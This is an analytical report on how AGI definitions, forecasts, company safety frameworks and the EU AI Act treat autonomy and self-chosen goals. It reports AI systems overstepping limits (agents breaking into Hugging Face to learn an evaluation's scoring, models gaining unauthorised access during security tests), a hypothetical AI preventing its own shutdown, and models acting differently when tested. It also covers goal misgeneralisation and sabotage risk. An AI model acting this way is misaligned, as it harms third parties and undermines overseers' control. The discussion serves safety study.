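Ngo's account of goal-directed agency helps identify what makes an agent dangerous. He worries about systems that seek power as a means to something else, and he lists six traits, each a matter of degree, that make this more likely. The last two columns below apply these traits to the battery example.

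| Trait | What it involves | Scientist AI alone | Scientist AI in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | Little, by design | Some, from seeing the results of its experiments |
| Planning | Considering many possible courses of action, including long ones | Only if a question asks for plans | Yes, if the program asks for them |
| Consequentialism | Choosing plans by their outcomes | No | Yes |
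| Scale | Caring about distant and long-term effects | No | Depends on the goal in the program |
| Coherence | Working as a whole towards one plan | No | Yes |
| Flexibility | Changing the plan as circumstances change | No | Yes |

None of the six traits concerns who chose the goal. Suppose a company's owners tell an AI system to maximise profits over the next twenty years. The system could have all six traits and might discover that bribing officials, hiding its accounts and preventing anyone from switching it off would help. It would have execution autonomy and extensive control over task selection, but its owners would have assigned its final goal entirely. The laboratory's assistant, which works on number theory in its idle hours, has chosen its own final goal, yet it might threaten nobody if that goal is only to think about the problem with the computers it already has.

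The content of a goal, as well as its scale, affects whether a system seeks power. Ngo points out that a highly agentic system might never seek power if its goal were to remain subordinate to people.

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of autonomy: achieving set objectives, adapting to changes in the environment, and developing one's own objectives. They see the greatest danger at the third level and oppose systems there that lack responsible human oversight, partly because a system that replaced its assigned goal could choose one that is disastrous for humanity. But they also say that autonomous weapons at the second level, which do not develop their own objectives, would be enough to threaten humanity's existence if they lacked such oversight.

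Goals that nobody assigned do add to the risk in one important way. A system can learn a goal in training that differs from the one its developers intended, and behave well until circumstances change. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The goal is self-directed in the sense that nobody specified it, although the system never deliberated about which goal to adopt. The system would still need execution autonomy to do much to pursue it. But it might look in every test like an obedient assistant with no goals of its own, so a law that applied only to systems known to set their own goals would not cover it.

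## Forecasting questions and the dates they produce

Forecasting when AGI will arrive requires a definition of AGI, so that someone can later decide whether the forecast came true. Forecasters call the conditions for deciding this "resolution criteria". The forecast date is for whatever the criteria describe, which may be very different from what readers think AGI means.

Some forecasts have no criteria. In October 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich made nine predictions in his annual *State of AI Report*, ending with "AGI 2027". Each year's report includes grades for earlier predictions, and this one listed two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the previous ten. But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report gives no definition of AGI by which to grade the new prediction. If the best system of 2027 can do any office job on request but never starts anything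 itself, Benaich could fairly count his prediction as either right or wrong.

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public into a single estimate, has two long-running questions about AGI. The older one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), is presumably by Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded Metaculus and later made autonomy the first word of his own definition of AGI. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the criteria for the harder one, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Both questions require a single software system to meet four conditions.

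| Question | Condition | Autonomy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | None |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to | None |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section, from images of the pages | None |
| Weakly general | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms | Execution autonomy |
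| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it | None |
| General | Assemble a detailed model car, given suitable robotic hardware | Execution autonomy |
| General | Average at least 90% on a set of exam questions from many fields | None |
| General | Solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews | Very little |

The criteria for general AI require a robot to assemble a model car "autonomously", but the robot receives "human-readable instructions", so a person has chosen the car and the order of assembly is given. The robot has to decide how to grip each part and what to do when it drops a screw. The conditions for weakly general AI require about as much autonomy. A system playing *Montezuma's Revenge* must find its own way through the rooms, but the question writer decided that it should visit all of them.

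The Turing tests come closest to testing for self-directed goal setting, because a judge could ask contestants what they want to do over the next ten years. A system's answer must be convincing, but it need not be true. A system that invents an ambition to open a bakery because someone told it to pass as human does as well as one that really has ambitions.

Both questions also require the system to be unified. According to the fine print, which Matuschak quotes, it must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while building the model. It does these things when asked. With robotic hands, the battery laboratory's assistant could meet all the conditions without ever having started a project.

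The easier question was open in mid-2026, and the harder one was still open late that year. The estimates below are medians, so forecasters collectively gave a 50% chance of an earlier date.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| Mid-2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Late 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 |

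The forecast for general AI moved more than three years closer in about a year. But forecasters remained very uncertain. In mid-2026, the middle half of Metaculus's distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Metaculus's estimate for weakly general AI has gone back and forth. At one point earlier in 2026, it was 23 June 2028. Some years before that, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, but that month passed without the question resolving.

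Some of the conditions have little to do with ability, so that January forecast was not necessarily too optimistic about AI. The SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data. Developers train leading models on much of the public internet, so these models have probably seen many more. A strict judge could reject all of them however good they are at mathematics. The contest named in the first condition is also no longer held. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. Another Turing test could replace the contest, but somebody would have to judge whether it is similar enough.

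The forecast date for general AI may depend mostly on progress in robotics. *Forecasting AGI* (2025), a review of such questions, identifies robotic skill as the likely bottleneck, unless the programming benchmark contains so many errors that nobody could reach the required score. It adds that a system could meet all four conditions and still not be agentic enough to replace remote workers, or could do all intellectual work years before a robot can build the car. The 2030 date is therefore only a rough guide to when AI will work without supervision.

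The same criteria can also produce different dates. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Metaculus's question in a play-money market, which has shown an expected date of about 2036 with only 23 traders. Part of the difference may also come from how the dates are calculated. An expected date is an average, so a few bets on the 2090s make it later without moving a median much.

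### "Unaided machines"

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers about a broader milestone since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. One group predicted when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group predicted when labour would be fully automated, defined as when unaided machines can perform every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

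"Unaided", like "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's Charter, excludes joint work by a person and a machine, so both versions of the question require execution autonomy. "Every task" may also require task selection, since deciding which battery chemistry to fund could count as a task, but a respondent could easily picture tasks as things that somebody assigns. "Every occupation" more clearly includes such decisions, because it covers jobs such as chief scientist. Neither version requires the machine to have final goals of its own.

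The two wordings produced very different dates. The table shows the year by which the combined forecasts gave each outcome a 50% chance. Its 2016 figures draw on *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported a survey of 352 researchers.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023 the gap was 69 years. It should have been close to zero, because an occupation is a set of tasks, or one large task. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can therefore do every job. Combining tasks into a job may take extra skill, which could justify a small gap, but hardly one of 69 years.

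Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused it, but they list some differences between the questions. Only the first group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The second group had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers before the main question, and also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through particular jobs may make their difficulties more vivid. Respondents may also have associated occupations with physical work, or have answered when employers would adopt the machines, even though both groups were told to consider only feasibility.

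Another possible explanation is that the word "occupation" made people think of initiative. A respondent who pictured a surgeon or a researcher may have thought of somebody who notices what needs doing, and may have doubted that a machine would. This is only a guess, because the survey has no data to separate it from the other explanations.

The gap shows that wording can matter more than news. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years closer. Replacing "task" with "occupation" moved it more than five times as far in the other direction. The form of the question mattered too. When the survey asked researchers for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance, they put it 17 years away. When the survey instead gave them years and asked for probabilities, the answer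 was 34 years. Adding "and sets its own goals" to a survey's definition of AGI would probably move the forecasts later, but part of the change could come from what the phrase brings to mind rather than from any judgement about how hard the extra requirement is.

These dates are now outdated. The same researchers expected AI to need about 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI disclosed a proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years later.

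### Beating the 90th-percentile professional

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduced the survey, reports that its 339 experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each round of questions. Most of the superforecasters qualified through earlier forecasting tournaments, and the rest through accurate forecasts on a public website.

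*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports AGI forecasts that a panel made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

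This definition doesn't mention autonomy, but it implies execution autonomy, because an accountant at the 90th percentile can finish the accounts without someone choosing each step for her. The cost condition is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because it covers the cost of running the system but not the wages of anyone who supervises it. A system that needed constant help would therefore fail only if the judges decided that it had not outperformed the professional by itself.

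Task selection is partly optional, and self-directed goal setting is not required at all. "Every" occupation includes chief scientists and company directors, but the system may fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job. If choosing next year's research programme is one of a chief scientist's twenty tasks, the system could do it badly and still qualify, even though it may be her most valuable work of the year.

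The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI in this sense would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

People who quote 2050 often drop the assumption, which makes the experts sound more confident than they were. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 was roughly 80% × 50%, or 40%. To reach 50% overall, the chance given that AGI comes this century has to be 62.5%, because 80% × 62.5% = 50%. On a straight line between 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, that happens in about 2057. (The calculation is rough, since it combines the medians of two separate answers.)

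The panel also decides whether AGI has arrived, and the milestone counts as met when more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists under the definition. A forecaster therefore has to predict the opinions of several hundred people as well as the technology. Some panellists may expect AGI to set its own goals, and they might hesitate to vote yes for a system that only does the tasks it is given, although nothing in the definition would justify this.

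The panel's dates are probably too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Those were short-term forecasts, so they are weak evidence about the 2040s. But a sign of the same error appeared while the survey was still running. The median expert expected METR's longest measured time horizon at 80% reliability to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in early May.

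| Question | Execution autonomy | Task selection | Self-directed goal setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | For the video game | No | No |
| Metaculus, general AI | For the model car | No | No |
| AI Impacts, every task | Yes | If choosing work counts as a task | No |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Yes | Mostly, within the 90% | No |

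These forecasts therefore do not show when AI systems will choose their own final goals, so a person who thinks AGI requires this cannot use the dates without adjusting them.

### What an extra condition does to a date

Adding a condition to a milestone either delays it or leaves its date unchanged. The size of the delay depends on how likely the new condition is to be met once the old ones are. For example, a forecaster might consider systems that match people across most cognitive tasks, and then ask whether any such system will also set its own goals.

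| By the end of | Chance of the capability | Chance of self-directed goal setting, given the capability | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 2035 | 70% | 60% | 42% |
| 2040 | 80% | 80% | 64% |

Each number in the last column is the product of the two before it. For 2035, 70% × 60% = 42%. Under a definition that requires only capability, the median is 2030. With the extra condition, the chance rises from 42% in 2035 to 64% in 2040, and linear interpolation puts the median at about 2037.

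Two people who share all the forecaster's beliefs could publish "AGI by 2030" and "AGI by 2037" because only the second counts goal setting as part of AGI, and a newspaper could report them as an optimist and a sceptic. The seven-year gap is small compared with the 69 years between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, because she expects goal setting to follow capability fairly quickly.

The number to multiply by is the chance that some AI system will set its own goals by 2035 *given* that a capable system exists. A common mistake is to use the overall chance instead, and the two can differ a lot. The conditional chance is higher if a developer who has just built a very capable system finds it easy to give it more freedom, and lower if fear of such a system makes everybody more careful.

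### When developers can decide the answer

The conditional chance might instead stay at 40%, because most developers see no use for a machine with its own final goals. The joint chances would then be 20%, 28% and 32%. Even if capability became certain, the joint chance could never exceed 40%, so the forecast would have no median year. A person who gives human-level capability an even chance by 2030 would therefore forecast that AGI with its own final goals will probably never arrive.

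This is a realistic possibility, since customers have little reason to pay for self-chosen goals and several researchers want to forbid them. Such goals might still appear by accident in training. But if they appear only when developers fail to prevent them, a forecast of AGI under this definition is partly a forecast of how well safety research goes.

Laws affect the forecast in a similar way. Suppose the chance of capability by 2040 is 80%, and that a capable system has a 90% chance of setting its own goals if governments permit it and a 10% chance if they forbid it. A forecaster who gives a ban a 50% chance would put the conditional chance that a capable system sets its own goals at 50%, and the joint chance of capability and goal setting by 2040 at 40%. If an election then lowers her estimate of a ban to 25%, the conditional chance rises to 70% and the joint chance to 56%. Her median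 date moves from after 2040 to before it, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

Existing questions have this problem on a smaller scale. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, which depends on a demanding Turing test, forecasters argue that no company will train a system to deceive people well enough to pass. A judge can expose most commercial models by asking for something their developers have trained them to refuse. Companies also have little reason to train a leading model on data containing fewer than ten SAT exams. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires a system to be commercially available, so a company could postpone the date of AGI under that definition by not selling its best model.

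AI Impacts tried to remove developers' choices from its forecasts. In its questions about individual tasks, it called a task feasible if a leading laboratory "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to", and it told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would. The same wording would work for self-directed goal setting, and the forecast would again be about what is technically possible. However, the answer would be hard to check. This isn't a problem for a survey, which only collects opinions, but Metaculus has to resolve its questions, and it would have no evidence for doing so if no laboratory chose to run the experiment.

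The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its Automated Coder milestone by a hypothetical choice. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The milestone can be reached without anyone being dismissed. This is a sensible way to measure usefulness, since a company's preferences reflect what a system does for it. It would work poorly for self-chosen goals, because a company might not want its system to set its own goals even if the system could.

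### Asking whether a system sets its own goals

A few questions come closer to self-directed goal setting. Metaculus' *When will an artificial intelligence achieve the main ending* (2025) concerns the puzzle game *The Talos Principle*, which the AI must finish "without being explicitly told about this goal". The game's designers wrote the ending, so the AI has to infer a goal, as in ARC-AGI-3, rather than set its own. The median answer was December 2033, but only five people had made a forecast, compared with about 1,900 for general AI.

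Forecasters can also predict the effects of autonomy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panellists predicted when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gave a 50% chance by the end of 2032 and the median superforecaster by the end of 2033. Five people could hardly direct every step of such a business, so its AI systems would probably have to choose many of their own tasks. This is a good question because anybody can check a valuation and a headcount. But investors might also pay $10 billion for five famous researchers with no product, and in either case the owners would still decide what the company is for.

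To test for final goals that nobody assigned, a question writer would need something like the following procedure:

1. Testers give a system tools, a memory and a month of computing time. They describe the tools but don't invite it to explore or choose a project.
2. They record any project that it starts and keeps up for at least a week.
3. They repeat the test on copies of the system with differently worded descriptions. If the project changes with the wording, it was probably a response to the prompt.
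4. They tell the system that the project will benefit nobody, give it other work for a day, and see whether it returns to the project afterwards.
5. A panel chosen in advance examines the records and votes on whether anyone specified the goal.

Each step leaves room for dispute. A system with goals of its own might fail the fourth step because its developer trained it to be agreeable, and a system that is just bad at dropping tasks might pass it. A developer who wanted publicity could train a system to develop unusual interests and defend them, and the panel would have to decide whether that counts as assigning the goal. The panel would also need detailed information about the training, which companies rarely publish.

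The condition is also hard to word. A short program could choose an encyclopedia article at random each morning and tell the battery laboratory's assistant to pursue the subject for its own sake. No person chose the subject, so a loosely written question might resolve as "yes" immediately. If the writer rules this out by requiring that the goal come from the system's own values, the judges must establish what a machine values, and the question might never resolve.

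Most question writers leave out self-directed goal setting for practical reasons. A question that resolves as "Ambiguous" wastes the effort of everyone who answered it, and one that depends on a panel's vote rewards people for guessing what the panel will think. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of possible forecasting questions, separates those suitable for a tournament from those that nobody could resolve with reasonable effort. Questions about self-directed goal setting currently probably belong in the second group. Questions about exam scores, robots and company valuations are easier to resolve because they can be checked against public evidence.

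A writer who cares about self-chosen goals can split the question in two. The first part asks when a system will reach a given level of capability, and the second asks whether, within five years of that, any developer will release one that passes a test like the one above. Readers could multiply the answers, and if the combined forecast changed, they could see whether forecasters had changed their minds about the technology or about the people who control it.

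## Company safety frameworks and the EU AI Act

Several AI companies and the European Union have rules that require action once an AI system reaches a particular level of ability, known as a capability threshold. A badly worded rule can leave a dangerous system without safeguards. Most of these rules name specific abilities, such as automating AI research, instead of using the term AGI, so people can apply them without agreeing on what general intelligence is.

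### From self-replication to automated research

The first company frameworks treated a model's ability to act alone as a danger in itself. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised stronger safeguards once a model was capable of autonomous replication and adaptation, which means copying itself, acquiring resources and adapting to new circumstances without help. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar thresholds over the next eight months. All three companies have since replaced these thresholds with ones based on a model's ability to do AI research.

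| Date | Framework | How it treated autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | Self-replication triggers stronger safeguards |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | "Model autonomy" is one of four risk categories and covers both self-replication and automated AI research |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, version 1 | One threshold for acquiring resources and running copies of itself, and two for AI research |
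| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Self-replication only prompts further testing; a new threshold covers AI research |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 2 | The self-replication threshold disappears, and the research thresholds stay |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | The research threshold splits into automating entry-level research and dramatically speeding up progress |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | "AI self-improvement" replaces model autonomy |
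| February to July 2026 | Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 | A single threshold for automated research and development |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the October 2024 change. The company had chosen self-replication so that it had a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but later decided that the levels it first considered did not call for the stronger safeguards. It added AI research because AI that improves AI could advance faster than anyone could evaluate it.

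OpenAI still studies self-replication. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company put self-replication in a new group of "research" categories, along with concealing capabilities, evading safeguards and preventing shutdown. Reaching a given level in these categories does not automatically trigger safeguards.

The change shifted the thresholds' focus from independence toward useful work. A system that automates research does something its developer wants and will probably ask for. The older thresholds came closer to self-directed goal setting because a system that survives on rented computers has to maintain itself, although a person could also tell a system to copy itself.

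### When AI research counts as automated

The three frameworks measure the automation of AI research differently. The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Threshold | What reaches it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research and development | Models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly helped cause |
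| OpenAI, High self-improvement | A model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | A model whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
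| Google DeepMind, automation | A model that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

None of these thresholds requires a model to have final goals that nobody assigned. OpenAI's High threshold describes an assistant, who works on someone else's project. The threshold of replacing a whole research staff requires more, because some of those people decide which experiments are worth running. A model could make those decisions when asked, so even this threshold requires only that it be able to select tasks, not that it do so unprompted.

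This is also where models have been weakest. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 before its June release and concluded that it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

Anthropic's second route, a doubling in the pace of progress, doesn't require any single system to work alone. In the policy's example, developers in an ordinary year use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if developers achieve that in one year. Thousands of assistants that each wait for a researcher's request could in principle produce this doubling. By contrast, Recursive AI, one of the types in the psychometric paper, has to do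 the research without human input.

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic also would not consider the threshold met if AI greatly sped up research but the overall pace of progress stayed constant because other sources of progress ran out. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and admits that this has been hard to put into practice.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic came very close to this threshold and then declared that it had met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR used the private version of Anthropic's report to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor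 of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be a gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. But a day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not itself met the threshold and did not seem close to replacing its research staff.

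Acting on a forecast makes sense here, since the research behind a faster trend is already over by the time the trend shows up in benchmarks. But outsiders can do little to check such a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. OpenAI's threshold has a similar weakness. The online post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that in the safety documentation for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator.

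### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI, which he considers imprecise. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he defined powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work in every way a person at a computer can. Besides answering questions, it autonomously completes tasks that people give it, which can take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would. Anthropic gave a similar description in its March 2025 recommendations to the White House and expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

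This definition requires execution autonomy and some goal inference, since a good employee knows when an instruction is unclear. It does not require self-directed goal setting, because somebody gives the system its tasks. The battery laboratory's assistant could therefore count as powerful AI if it could finish a month-long project alone, even if it never proposed one. No duty in the Responsible Scaling Policy depends on the term "powerful AI".

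### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A capability threshold concerns what an AI system could do if it tried, or if someone directed it to. Safety researchers also assess the system's propensities, meaning what it tends to do. The laboratory's AI assistant might be able to falsify a safety test but have no tendency to do so.

Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, together with a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". These systems cross the threshold if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic adds the condition "if directed toward this goal, either deliberately or inadvertently". The threshold would therefore be the same whether a spy gave the system the goal or the goal emerged by accident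 in training.

A system's tendencies matter once it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic then recommends that the developer make a strong argument that its systems won't carry out such sabotage. The argument can rest on limited ability, on restrictions and monitoring, or on evidence that the systems have no tendency to deceive, manipulate or sabotage. For systems that can automate research, the developer should also show that it has not trained them, even inadvertently, to have dangerous goals.

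Self-directed goal setting mostly belongs in this assessment of tendencies. These rules address whether a goal is dangerous, regardless of who chose it. A system that secretly wanted to preserve itself would be a serious problem however capable it was, while an interest in number theory would probably not cause concern.

Google DeepMind's framework addresses the issue mainly by assessing a model's abilities. Its thresholds for "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out which steps would serve any given goal, depend on whether a model understands its situation and can evade oversight well enough to undermine human control. If a model lacks these abilities, its developers have less need to know what goals it has.

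### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a developer can combine the two kinds of evidence. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then argues that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

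METR published a review of this part of the report in October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

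A judgement based on an AI system's limited ability can quickly become outdated. As a simplified illustration with invented numbers, suppose the chance of catastrophic sabotage is the product of three probabilities.

| | Able to do it covertly | Would try, if able | Would succeed, if it tried | Chance of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year's model | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0.05% |
| A later model | 80% | 10% | 50% | 4% |
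| A later model with better evidence of good tendencies | 80% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.04% |

The first model is fairly safe, although nobody knows much about its goals. When ability rises to 80%, the risk becomes 80 times as large, even if the model's tendencies stay the same. To reduce the risk again, the developer needs much stronger evidence about those tendencies, better safeguards, or both.

Good evidence about tendencies is hard to get because a model may behave differently when it picks up signs that it is being tested. Anthropic lists this among the limitations in its report and says such awareness may be more common than it believes. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review of the report as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

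### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and they apparently adopted the attack as a subgoal because it would help with their task.

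A rule aimed only at systems that choose their own final goals would probably have missed this attack. One could object that the agents prioritized a high score over doing the task, and that nobody had assigned them that goal. If so, they had a final goal that came from training, which is a weak form of self-directed goal setting. But under either description, the attack would have done the same damage, and stronger isolation from the internet would have helped.

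The incident raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had crossed one of the company's own thresholds. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6, then its newest model, as High risk for cybersecurity. Its Critical level includes models that can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal, so here too OpenAI assumes that a person supplies the goal. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to say much more about how the threshold works. The same article says a model might have to find a more severe kind of vulnerability to qualify. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a more recent model.

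Anthropic also had smaller incidents that summer, when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to failures of operational security, motivated reasoning and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". This willingness is a tendency, but it concerns the means a system will use, not the ends it chooses. An assistant with no goals of its own could have it, and longer tasks would give it more opportunities to act on it.

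### Autonomy and generality in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to AI systems and to the general-purpose models inside them. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement.

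This requirement is very easy to meet. Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, a system can qualify even if a person enters all its inputs by hand, as long as no one controls or exactly specifies the output. Answering one question is enough for the battery laboratory's assistant to qualify. The definition also refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" without specifying who sets them, so it covers systems that choose their own final goals but does not require this.

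The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition does not mention autonomy, so the Act separates generality from autonomy, somewhat as Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" does.

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a hundredth of the cap Aguirre proposes, and crossing it triggers duties rather than a ban.

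The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power. Its criteria include the number of parameters, the quality of the training data, the number of users and the results of capability tests. Under capability tests, the Act lists how well a model learns new tasks, its "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can use. The Act doesn't define levels of autonomy or specify their weight. The Commission could therefore cite a high level of autonomy as a reason to designate a model, but a model can carry systemic risk without one.

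Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which goes into more detail. The code lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that these companies must always assess. Its list of possible sources of risk separates capabilities, such as operating autonomously and planning over long periods, from propensities, such as seeking power or resisting changes to one's goals. As in Anthropic's policy, self-directed goals are most relevant to propensities.

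The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk for some uses, such as selecting job applicants, and requires human oversight suited to the system's level of autonomy. Because this classification depends on use, a very autonomous system can fall outside it.

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found only one framework specifically for AI agents, Singapore's, and none in the EU or the United States. The Singapore framework, which dates from January 2026, says that agents usually plan and act over several steps "to achieve a user-defined goal". An agent with its own final goals would not fit that description, and although the word "usually" leaves room for one, the framework was evidently written with assigned goals in mind.

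### One research system under each set of rules

Suppose a company builds a model that, when told to, can do all the research of a leading AI laboratory for about what the laboratory's staff cost. It can design experiments, run them, interpret the results and, if asked, choose what to study next, but it never starts a project by itself. The company uses the model internally and also sells it in the EU, where the battery laboratory uses it as its assistant. Each company's framework is applied here as if that company had built the model.

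| Rule | Does the model reach the threshold? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Yes | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and risk reports with outside review |
| Anthropic, misalignment in high-stakes settings | Probably inside the company, but probably not at the battery laboratory | Reporting on the system's abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
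| OpenAI, High self-improvement | Yes | Strong security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | If it is superhuman or speeds up progress enough | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google DeepMind, automation of research | Yes | Stronger security, and a documented safety argument before release or large-scale internal use |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | Yes | Technical documentation, information for customers, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data |
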